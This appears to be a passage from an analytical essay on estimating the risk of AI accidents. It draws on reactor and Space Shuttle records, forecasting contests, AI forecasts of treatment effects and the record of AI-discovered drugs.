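| Way of counting, up to March 2011 | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every melted core | 5 | 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 | 0.1% |
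| Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 | 4% |
| Fukushima as one, without Chernobyl and reactors of its type | 2 | about 14,000 | 1 in 7,000 | 16% |
| United States only | 1 | about 3,700 | 1 in 3,700 | 17% |

Defenders of the study can point out that it examined two American plants and made no claim about Soviet designs. It also identified small leaks and operator error as major dangers, and both contributed to Three Mile Island. Critics can reply that dropping Chernobyl after the fact is a convenient choice of reference class, and that a full count would add earlier experimental and prototype reactors whose fuel melted. One tsunami disabled all three Fukushima cores, so they were not independent failures, and counting them separately makes the record look almost impossible under the study's estimate. An estimate for each reactor alone leaves out the risk that several will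 fail together.

The worldwide accident record suggests that the estimate was too low by a factor of roughly three to seven, though the estimate may not apply to reactors worldwide. The American record alone isn't enough to show whether it was accurate. A review panel reached a similar judgement in 1978, before any of these accidents. It said that it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty.

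Even a sevenfold error is small compared with the error that can result when an organisation states a safety target without such analysis. Price recalls that NASA managers set a target of one catastrophic failure per 100,000 Space Shuttle flights, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two of the craft. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% at the engineers' estimate and about one in a million at the managers' target.

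AI developers can't simply copy the reactor analysts' method. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers can divide a power network into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet do the same with a neural network. A new release or further training also changes the system, so a failure rate measured last year may no longer apply. The method still suits the equipment and checks around an AI system. A hospital could estimate how often a dose limit in the pump or a pharmacist's check would catch a bad dose, even if nobody could calculate from first principles how often the AI would order one.

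### Does any class fit an AI catastrophe?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no suitable reference class exists for human extinction caused by AI. They treat the suitability of a reference class as a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Car insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they use, which is good enough for insurance. Political upheavals are harder to estimate, and extinction from AI is much harder still. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

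They also don't think forecasters can fill the gap with judgement. In a months-long tournament that began in 2022, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while people with strong forecasting records gave a median of 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

A forecaster's good track record on ordinary questions is little help in choosing between estimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, we would need about 100 million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone could therefore exaggerate very small risks indefinitely without being detected.

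Price accepts that such probabilities are rough and disputed, but says this is normal in risk management. The Shuttle engineers had no large trials to draw on either. When we have to choose, doing nothing is one of the options, and it also relies on a guess about the risk. He adds that we should take worse disasters seriously at lower probabilities. For a threat to the whole species, he proposes the aviation figure of one in 10 million as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

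By that standard, the spread of the forecasts hardly matters. Even 0.38% is 38,000 times Price's limit, so any estimate in the experts' middle range leads to the same conclusion. That conclusion depends on whether all the forecasts could be too high. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think so, including that people who fear AI are more likely to join the groups that make forecasts about it. They also argue that governments need a justification the public can examine before imposing costly restrictions. Their case against basing laws on a particular percentage is strong, but it doesn't show that the risk is negligible, and it is compatible with cheap precautions that would make sense over a wide range of probabilities.

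Estimates are still possible for ordinary AI accidents, where far more comparable cases exist. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves rely heavily on precedent in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI is suited to ordinary safety engineering, including monitoring, fail-safes and giving a system only the access its job requires. They also expect adoption to be slow, because organisations must build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators. Slow adoption would limit N, the number of consequential actions, and leave time to correct mistakes.

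Their 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, extends the comparison to misuse. The early internet allowed worms to spread and fifteen-year-olds to bring down major websites. Society responded with better software and faster repairs rather than restrictions on computers. The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its abilities emerge in ways even its developers do not foresee.

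Calling AI a "normal technology" is a choice of reference class. The choice is reasonable for the dosing system, where a hospital can limit what the software does and compare its results with those of doctors. It is less convincing for a system that acts across many fields or can change its own tools, because earlier safety engineering depended on knowing what the machine was supposed to do. The internet's history is also less reassuring about accidents than it may seem, since most of the repairs came after the damage.

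### Estimates without a single correct class

Risk modellers are starting to move away from single precise figures. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Assessors also trace how features of a system could lead to harms in society, and work backwards from harms to features. The bands keep a weak guess from looking more exact than it is, though they don't make it accurate, and the written record lets other people see which assumptions to challenge.

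Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and compared two newer proposals. One writes out scenarios and estimates the likelihood and severity of each. The other uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, so new test results can update the whole estimate. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on best practice, although the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for companies to use "state of the art" methods. They focused on catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, so the modelling of everyday AI accidents has received less attention of this kind.

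For the dosing system, an honest first estimate would give the range and then weight the classes by causal similarity, meaning how far the same causes of harm, and the same safeguards, are at work. If wᵢ is the probability that class i is the right guide and pᵢ is its rate of harm, the combined rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Suppose we can't decide between the hospital negligence rate of 1% and the aviation rate of one in 10 million, so we give them equal weight. The combined rate is about 0.5%, or 50 injured patients a year. Replacing the aviation rate with zero would barely change this result. The estimate depends almost entirely on how likely the higher rate is to apply, so debate should focus on that probability.

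The expected harm here is 50 injured patients a year, because a half chance of 100 injuries contributes 50 however safe the alternative might be. Some forecasters average very different probabilities by multiplying them and taking a root. That method has its uses, but it is wrong for expected harm, and here it would give only 0.3 injured patients a year.

The hospital can then start to replace borrowed rates with its own. If it ran the system under close supervision for 1,000 patients, it should expect about ten injuries at the 1% rate and almost certainly none at the aviation rate. Seeing no injuries would make the 1% rate very hard to believe, but it wouldn't prove that the system is as safe as aviation, because the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 30 patients a year.

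Different models may still give different estimates for the same patient. Chang and colleagues describe three validated models of heart-disease risk that led to different advice on aspirin for at least 60% of the patients who might have received it. They recommend keeping all three models, comparing their predictions with outcomes in the groups where they differ, and correcting whichever did worse. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single event.

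A hospital can learn a dosing system's injury rate because the system makes thousands of similar decisions. The chance that one faulty update harms patients in every hospital at once is much harder to learn, because a thousand patients treated with one version of the software provide only one trial of that version.

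## Can AI foresee the harms of an action better than people?

A hospital that borrows an injury rate from human doctors is assuming that its dosing system will overlook roughly what doctors overlook. Optimists about AI accidents reject this. They expect a far more capable system to see harms coming that people missed, in which case every rate taken from human history is too high. Their argument has four premises:

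1. People could have foreseen most past harms from what somebody already knew.
2. An AI system can gather that knowledge, and simulate an action's results, better than people can.
3. It will do so before acting, and it or its operators will heed the result.
4. The harm that remains is small.

Whether the last premise holds depends on the other three together. Let F be the share of harm that was foreseeable, D the share of foreseeable harm that the AI detects, and A the share of detected harm that someone then prevents. The share that remains is

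1 − F × D × A

If all three are 90%, 27% of the harm remains. Each would have to be about 99.7% to offset a hundredfold increase in the number of actions.

### Were past harms foreseeable?

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter in a 2001 European collection on early warnings, women inspectors made similar reports in 1909 and 1910. These circulated widely among politicians, but no one refuted them or acted on them.

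In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about an asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom, and that the others had died at about thirty. Nobody checked the story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Britain introduced dust regulations in 1931, after an official study found that a quarter of 363 workers had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The authorities brought only two prosecutions before 1969. Gee and Greenberg estimated that asbestos would probably kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union in the 35 years after they wrote.

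*Too little too late*, a history of the 1931 regulations, objects that there were only isolated references to the danger before the late 1920s, and that linking them relies on hindsight. That is a good reason not to expect Deane's readers to have known how many people asbestos would kill, but they did have reason to look further. Deane had suggested what mortality statistics to collect, and tracing nine dead workers from one factory needed no new science. An AI system with the inquiry's papers might well have asked for this follow-up.

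Nobody could see other parts of the danger at the time. Lung cancer from asbestos takes 20 to 25 years to appear, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, takes about 40. Factories kept improving their dust control in the meantime, so the recorded deaths always reflected older conditions, and nobody could tell how dangerous the current ones were. Gee and Greenberg call this gap in knowledge the "latency lacuna". An AI system that had read everything published by 1955 would have had the same gap, because the deaths from that year's conditions had not yet happened.

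The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the sequel to the collection with the asbestos chapter, has more cases of ignored evidence. Many experts warned against leaded petrol in 1925, when an equally effective alcohol additive was available. In the late 1960s and 1970s, water suppliers in New England laid pipes with a plastic lining that leached a toxic solvent. The solvent's side effects were already in the medical literature, because doctors had used it to treat hookworm.

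Some of the harm from the mercury poisoning at Minamata, Japan, was foreseeable. Investigators identified the disease in 1956 and attributed it to a chemical factory's waste, but the factory kept using the process responsible until 1968. The damage to unborn children, however, surprised experts, because doctors agreed at the time that the mercury could not cross the placenta. An AI system trained on the medical journals of the day would probably have learned the same mistake.

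Collections of ignored warnings can't show what share of all harms were foreseeable. The review of weed-control insects by Hinz and colleagues gives a better estimate because it covered every known attack on other plants. The cases Hinz and colleagues judged predictable make F about 53%. Nearly all the others involved plants that nobody had tested. An optimist can fairly count many of these as foreseeable too, since a diligent system could have asked for the tests. F might then approach 97%, but only for a system that knows which experiments to ask for and waits for the results.

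### Forecasting events

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting news events, and they are usually compared with superforecasters, people with some of the best records in forecasting contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had likely caught up. Half the questions on ForecastBench, the Institute's ongoing test, come from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

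The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The Institute found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between the system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41), but this doesn't show that they are equally accurate.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, points out in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Teams do better than individuals, and forecasters normally update their answers. The Institute acknowledges the age of its human baseline and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

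In later contests, AI systems and people made their forecasts at the same time. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

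These live contests are better evidence than the tests behind earlier claims of parity, many of which used questions whose answers were already public. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that the answers to such questions can leak into the information the AI receives.

It is less clear how much of the skill comes from the AI. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and that none did demonstrably better. The Institute also runs basic models with and without the price. Without it, they scored about 51.5, on a scale where answering "50%" every time scores 50. With it, they scored about 68, but copying the price unchanged would have scored nearly 71. The best entries have search tools that these basic models lack, so they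 may depend on the price much less. Still, nobody runs a betting market on whether a new dosing rule will hurt patients, so an AI system would have to foresee such harm without a market price.

### Forecasting what an action will change

Most questions in these contests ask what will happen, but to avoid doing harm, a system has to know what would happen if it acted and what would happen if it didn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the top superforecasters.

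Even a correct answer to an "if" question can mislead about an action's effects. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are frail, and 10% of frail patients and 1% of the others die regardless of treatment. A new drug has no effect, but doctors give it to 80% of frail patients and 20% of the rest. Then 8.2% of the patients who receive the drug die, compared with 2.8% of those who don't. The correct answer to "If a patient receives this drug, how likely is death?" is therefore 8.2%, although the drug causes none of those deaths.

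To find what the drug itself does, a forecaster has to estimate the risk separately for each kind of patient, z, and then average over all patients:

P(death | we give the drug) = sum over z of P(death | drug, z) × P(z)

This gives 5.5% both with and without the drug. Alexander notes that an AI could do the same for many conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but easy for a machine. The answer is right only if the list includes everything that affects both who gets the drug and who dies. If something is missing, the calculation won't show it.

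The forecasting contests also tend to use questions that resolve within months, because people don't want to wait decades for a score. Their results therefore provide little evidence about predicting harms that develop as slowly as mesothelioma.

### Forecasts of treatment effects

Randomised trials offer a better test, because they measure what an intervention changes. Economists often publish a detailed plan, called a pre-registration, before a trial begins. An AI can forecast the result from this plan, and a researcher can check the forecast once the result comes out.

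Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, did this with studies whose results first became public in 2026, nearly all of them randomised. She tested each model only on results released after its knowledge cut-off. One AI model wrote questions from the plans alone, and another reviewed the questions. One question was how a set of pricing schemes would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something. The models being tested then gave a forecast and a range for each question, without internet access or other tools. Of 14,103 questions, 1,459 from 36 papers matched the published results clearly enough to use.

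Vivalt converted all the effects to standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely an outcome varies between people. If exam marks have an SD of 100 points, an error of 0.05 SD is five points. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers released from May onwards.

| Forecast | Median error (SD) | Mean error (SD) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
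| The average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Earlier studies of the same intervention and outcome (a different, older sample) | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

Always predicting no effect would have given a mean squared error of 0.040, and Astra's error was a little over half that. Part of Astra's error came from the trials, because a trial with few participants measures its effect imprecisely. Subtracting that noise, where Vivalt could estimate it, left an error of about 0.015.

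The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. Only the oldest model, GPT-5.1, fell clearly short, at 65.3%. Wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, so the width of a range helped indicate how accurate the forecast was.

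Vivalt took several precautions against models remembering results. She excluded papers whose findings had appeared early, asked the models to report anything they recalled, and showed that each model still beat the average-effect forecast after she removed up to half of the papers it had predicted best. Studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. Even so, this is strong evidence that AI can predict the ordinary effects of many interventions, and it is the most encouraging result so far for D, the share of foreseeable harm that an AI detects.

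### Why small errors say little about rare harms

In Vivalt's sample, relatively few interventions made the measured outcome worse, and the models seldom predicted that one would. Unusually large forecast errors on a few papers accounted for much of the mean squared error. Neither the median error nor the mean shows whether a forecaster can identify the rare intervention that makes the outcome much worse.

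Suppose that 990 of 1,000 interventions improve an outcome by 0.1 SD and the other ten worsen it by 2 SD. A forecaster who predicts an improvement of 0.1 SD every time has a median error of zero and a mean error of 0.021. Both errors are smaller than Astra's, but the forecaster has missed all ten harmful interventions. The misses raise the mean squared error to 0.044, but that figure wouldn't show which interventions to avoid.

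An average can also hide harm to a few people. If a programme sets back one participant in a thousand by 5 SD, the average falls by 0.005 SD, about a tenth of Astra's median error. A model could therefore forecast the average almost perfectly without predicting that anyone would be hurt. Ranges meant to hold 80% of results don't help much, because they are designed to leave out outcomes as unlikely as a one-in-a-thousand harm.

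The questions also came from the trial plans, so they covered only outcomes that researchers had thought to measure. Questions drawn from a similar plan for introducing the cane toad would have covered beetles and sugar yields, and a model could have answered them well without considering which animals eat toads.

The 862 questions concern only 21 papers, and a hidden danger in one intervention may affect all the questions about it. The test is therefore smaller than the number of forecasts makes it look for judging how well AI foresees harm. Even if none of 21 interventions did serious harm, the true rate of serious harm among similar interventions could be as high as 13%.

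### Simulated people

An AI system can also simulate the people an action would affect. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to forecast the results of 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and nearly 120,000 participants. They had the model answer in the role of many different Americans, with and without each experimental message, and used the difference as the forecast. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled guesses of human forecasters. In another set of larger studies, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those for experts' forecasts.

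Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, warns against treating such success as evidence of understanding. GPT-4 often ranked messages well but estimated their effects at about twice the real size. Simulations of people may also underrepresent minority views and be less accurate for groups that write little online, whom planners often overlook too.

Many real effects in these experiments were small, so a forecast of no effect was often nearly right. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, checked GPT-4's forecasts for 156 of the main comparisons against a forecast of no effect. GPT-4 came within 0.2 SD of the human result in 58 cases, and "no effect" would have done so in 42 of those. Random variation alone would have produced fewer than two cases like the other 16, so GPT-4 did predict some real effects. Its squared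 error was only 10% lower than that of always predicting zero, but correcting for its overestimates of effect size increased this reduction to 66%.

Newer models seem to exaggerate effects less. In Vivalt's data, a 1 SD increase in Astra's forecast went with a 0.86 SD increase in the real effect, although her models forecast effects directly instead of simulating the participants.

A language model that imitates people's answers realistically may still misjudge how an action would affect them. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The models imitated individual answers about as well as simple statistical formulas did, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were twice as large as the formulas' errors. When Li and Ji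 chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, the errors about effects grew in eight of nine comparisons.

The largest errors were in predicting what people did rather than what they believed. Belief in climate change was barely correlated with taking action among the real participants (0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 among the simulated ones. A planner who relied on these simulations would expect people to act on their opinions far more than they do. The models were small and already old by 2026, so the size of the errors may be different in current ones. But whatever the model, a developer who has no real experiment to compare with can check only whether the simulated people seem realistic.

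Repeating a simulation may not expose its mistakes either. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, asked GPT models to pick the true conclusion from three options for 276 economics experiments. Average accuracy was 78%. The models were right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, often where the experiment involved ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. On that 18%, asking a system the same question ten times would probably produce ten confident wrong answers. Asking a second system helps only if it doesn't make the same error.

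### Would anyone heed the forecast?

The histories of ignored warnings suggest that people could have foreseen many harms, but that foresight does not necessarily lead to prevention. At Minamata, the factory's owner, Chisso, knew that it was discharging mercury and obstructed research, and the government put industrial growth ahead of public health. When the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving asbestos workers had ten times the normal rate of lung cancer, directors of the company that had commissioned his study tried to suppress it. Better forecasts would not have removed these motives. If an AI system only advises, people may ignore its warnings as they ignored Deane's.

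Optimists can reply that an AI system acting on its own has no factory to protect, so if its aim is acceptable, it has less reason than Chisso did to ignore evidence of harm. This is an advantage, but the company running the system still decides how much time it can spend checking for harm.

Checking also costs something, and a sensible system won't do it thoroughly before every action. A check is worth its cost only if

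cost of the check < p × s × d

where p and s are again the chance and the size of the harm, and d is the chance that the check catches it. If p is one in 10,000, s is $1 million and d is one half, the system should spend up to $50. If it believes that the worst outcome is a loss of $1,000, it should spend no more than five cents. The decision about how hard to look therefore depends on an estimate made before looking. The student who released the Morris worm thought it harmless, and a system with the same belief would have skipped the expensive check.

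An AI that foresees most harms can still be useless if it gives too many false warnings. Suppose it reviews 10,000 proposals, of which 50 would do serious harm. It flags 45 of those 50, but also 5% of the harmless ones, or about 498. Only about one warning in twelve is correct, and people who notice this will soon start approving flagged proposals without much thought.

The European Environment Agency thinks that fear of false alarms is exaggerated. Two of its contributors examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated a danger that did not exist, and found only four clear examples. One was the American response to swine flu in 1976, which itself led to some deaths. But the count started from alleged cases of needless regulation, so it left out warnings that officials rightly ignored. It therefore can't show how often a warning is correct when it first arrives, which is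 what a decision-maker needs to know when choosing whether to stop.

### What no forecaster could know

Some harm would remain even if an AI used all available knowledge and everyone heeded it. One reason is chaos, in which small errors about the present grow exponentially. If an error starts at size e and doubles every k days, it reaches a size E that ruins the forecast after

k × log₂(E ÷ e) days

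If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about 20 days, and measuring them a million times more precisely extends it by about 40. The gain is smaller in the real atmosphere because errors at small scales grow faster. A more intelligent forecaster can make better use of the available measurements but can't make up for missing ones.

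Chaos limits detailed forecasts much more than general ones. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Brisbane on a given day next year, but we know that summer there will be warmer than winter. People didn't need a long-range simulation to notice that toads can't catch beetles high in the sugar cane, so few of the famous blunders can be blamed on chaos.

Forecasting is also hard because people react to forecasts, which was the last of Merton's causes of unanticipated consequences. Suppose an AI publishes a forecast, f, of the share of a town's residents who will drive away before a storm. People dislike traffic, so the share that leaves is 0.8 − 0.5f. If the AI forecasts 80%, only 40% leave. But if it allows for the reaction and forecasts 53%, then 53% leave. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that there is always a forecast that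 stays correct after people react to it, provided the reaction changes smoothly with the forecast.

Sudden reactions can make a correct public forecast impossible. Suppose an AI forecasts the share of people who will leave an area. If everyone leaves when the forecast is 50% or lower, and everyone stays when it is higher, any number the AI publishes will be wrong. The AI could keep its forecast secret, but then it couldn't use it to warn anyone. Opponents who study the system and do the opposite of what it predicts create a similar problem.

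The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history. We can't predict by scientific methods what we will come to know, because if we already knew what we will discover, we would have discovered it already. So we can't predict the part of history that depends on new knowledge. The same holds for the effects of many actions. Someone who had published the design of the Transformer in 2000 could not have listed all its effects without working out what other people would later build with it.

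Popper's argument allows for much useful foresight. He accepted that social scientists can predict what a policy will do under stated conditions. Forecasters can also estimate the probability of a discovery without making it, such as the chance of a new vaccine within five years. And a superhuman AI might make in a week discoveries that would take people decades, and could then foresee much that people can't.

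But Popper argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them. An AI system can anticipate human inventions if it thinks faster than people do, but once other AI systems do much of the inventing, it has to anticipate the inventions of machines that think as fast as it does.

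## Did better modelling prevent surprise harms in drug development?

Drug developers face more basic limits on prediction than the one in Popper's argument. They may know the position of every atom in a new molecule and still be unable to tell whether it will help or hurt patients. Drug development is a fair test of whether better modelling prevents surprises, because researchers aim to help patients, predict a drug's effects before anyone takes it, and are required by regulators to measure its actual effects. Over the past half-century, they have also gained much better chemistry, laboratory screening and computing.

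A drug that looks promising in cells and animals must pass three phases of human trials and then a regulator's review. The trial sizes below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), via AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The success rates come from a count for 2011 to 2020 by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group.

| Stage | Who takes the drug | Main question | Share that move on |
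|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 100 people | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 52% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | 29% |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | 58% |
| Review | Nobody new | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91% |

Multiplying the four rates gives 7.9%, so about 92% of candidates failed between the first human trial and approval. Counts of other drugs and years give slightly higher approval rates. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) puts approvals at about 10% of programmes, and KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* puts them at around 12%, a rate that has changed little in decades. Phase II has the lowest pass rate because it is usually the first good test of whether a drug works in people who have the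 disease.

### Better tools and fewer drugs per dollar

*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of around 80-fold. This happened even though research tools kept improving. During the 1980s and 1990s, for example, new methods increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 times.

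Much of this decline has little to do with bad prediction. A new drug has to compete with a growing stock of cheap old ones that work, and regulators tend to ask for more evidence after each safety scandal. The trend therefore shows only that better tools weren't enough to make successful drugs cheaper, not that models got worse. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. The IQVIA Institute, part of a health-data company, reported in *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* that the industry's composite success rate reached 10.8% that year, its highest since 2018. But it reported in *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) that the improvement in productivity had not lasted.

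Modelling has succeeded at narrower tasks. *Can the pharmaceutical industry reduce attrition rates?* (Kola and Landis, 2004) attributes about 40% of drug failures in trials in 1991 to the way the body absorbed, distributed, broke down or removed the drug. By 2000 the share was under 10%. Companies had learned to look for these problems early, for instance by exposing compounds to human liver enzymes before choosing one to develop.

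Removing the cause of 40% of failures would still leave most drug candidates failing. Suppose 100 candidates enter trials and 90 fail, 36 of them because of poor absorption or metabolism. Of the other 64, ten succeed. If chemists fix the 36 and these then succeed at the same rate as the other 64, approvals rise from 10 to about 16. The remaining 30 or so still fail because they don't work or aren't safe. The industry doesn't seem to have achieved even this gain, perhaps because companies moved on to harder diseases.

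Genetics can help predict whether acting on a particular protein will change a disease, a question that chemistry leaves open. Someone who inherits a weak version of a gene has in effect spent a lifetime on a drug that partly blocks the gene's protein. If such people seldom get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein may prevent it. Minikel and colleagues matched 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease against databases of genetic findings. Drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to the market as those without it, and the benefit was greatest in phases II and III. If 10% of all drugs succeed, roughly 24% of those with genetic support do, compared with 9% of the others. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* reports that trials that ended early had genetic support less often than other trials.

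Researchers made most of these genetic discoveries after the drug programmes had begun, so the comparison relies partly on hindsight. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) checked whether genetic evidence predicted later successes. It did for diseases caused by a fault in a single gene. Companies have been slow to use this knowledge. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for only 4.8% of the target–disease pairings then in trials, compared with 4.2% of those that companies had stopped developing. Much of the evidence is new, and on average 13 years have passed between a genetic discovery and the first trial that built on it.

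Even good genetic evidence can mislead. Genetic studies had long linked high levels of lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol, to heart disease. Novartis developed the drug pelacarsen to lower those levels. In September 2026, Novartis said the drug had not cut the risk of a major heart attack or stroke in a late-stage trial, according to KSL.

### Drugs that AI helped to discover

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) was the first systematic count of AI-discovered drugs, and it covered the pipelines of companies built around AI. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review that gives the underlying numbers, 21 of the 24 candidates with phase I results had succeeded, as had four of the ten with phase II results.

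The strength of the phase I result for AI-discovered drugs depends on the usual success rate. If that rate is 52%, luck alone would produce at least 21 successes in 24 about three times in 10,000. The FDA's guide gives a usual rate of about 70%, which raises the chance to about 4%. The phase II result is much weaker evidence. At the industry's rate of 29%, at least four successes in ten would happen about a third of the time. For AI-discovered drugs, the true phase II success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

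The results probably differ between phases because the phases test different things. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains, phase I mainly tests whether people tolerate the molecule and how their bodies handle it. Phase II tests whether the idea about the disease is right. Like the laboratory methods of the 1990s, AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates and processes well. Genetic evidence, by contrast, helps most in phases II and III and least in phase I.

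Some of the phase I advantage may come from the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the argument that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* says that many of the reported outcomes came from the companies themselves, which use the label "AI-discovered" for very different amounts of AI involvement.

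Newer figures haven't settled the matter. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares AI-assisted programmes at small companies with other programmes at similar-sized companies. The AI-assisted programmes had a 75% success rate in phase I, substantially higher than their peers. In phase II, the two groups had about the same success rate. Too few AI-assisted programmes had finished phase III to analyse. Roland argues that if AI were merely getting weak drugs through phase I, more of them would have failed in phase II. That is a fair point in AI's favour, but Roland also warns that the sample is small and that success rates across the industry haven't moved.

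PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a comparison more favourable to AI, with phase II success rates of 45% for AI companies and 29% for the whole industry, but it also relies on limited data. Roland's comparison is probably the better guide because it matches companies by size. A consultancy's survey, IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), cites a conference paper that found 117 AI-assisted drugs and other treatments in human trials. Only eight had completed phase II, so a few more successes or failures could still change the comparison.

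Some of the individual failures were clearly failures of prediction. The British company BenevolentAI tested an eczema cream on 91 adults. The cream was safe but did not relieve their itching or inflammation. Verge Genomics used AI to find a target for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists its drug among the field's high-profile setbacks. The company expected the drug to lower blood levels of a protein that indicates nerve damage, but according to IntuitionLabs the levels rose.

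The best result so far is for zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two phase III trials, 61% and 52% of patients had at least a 90% improvement in their skin after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on placebo. In a later trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of over 35% of patients, more than 2.5 times the rate for a rival pill, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug.

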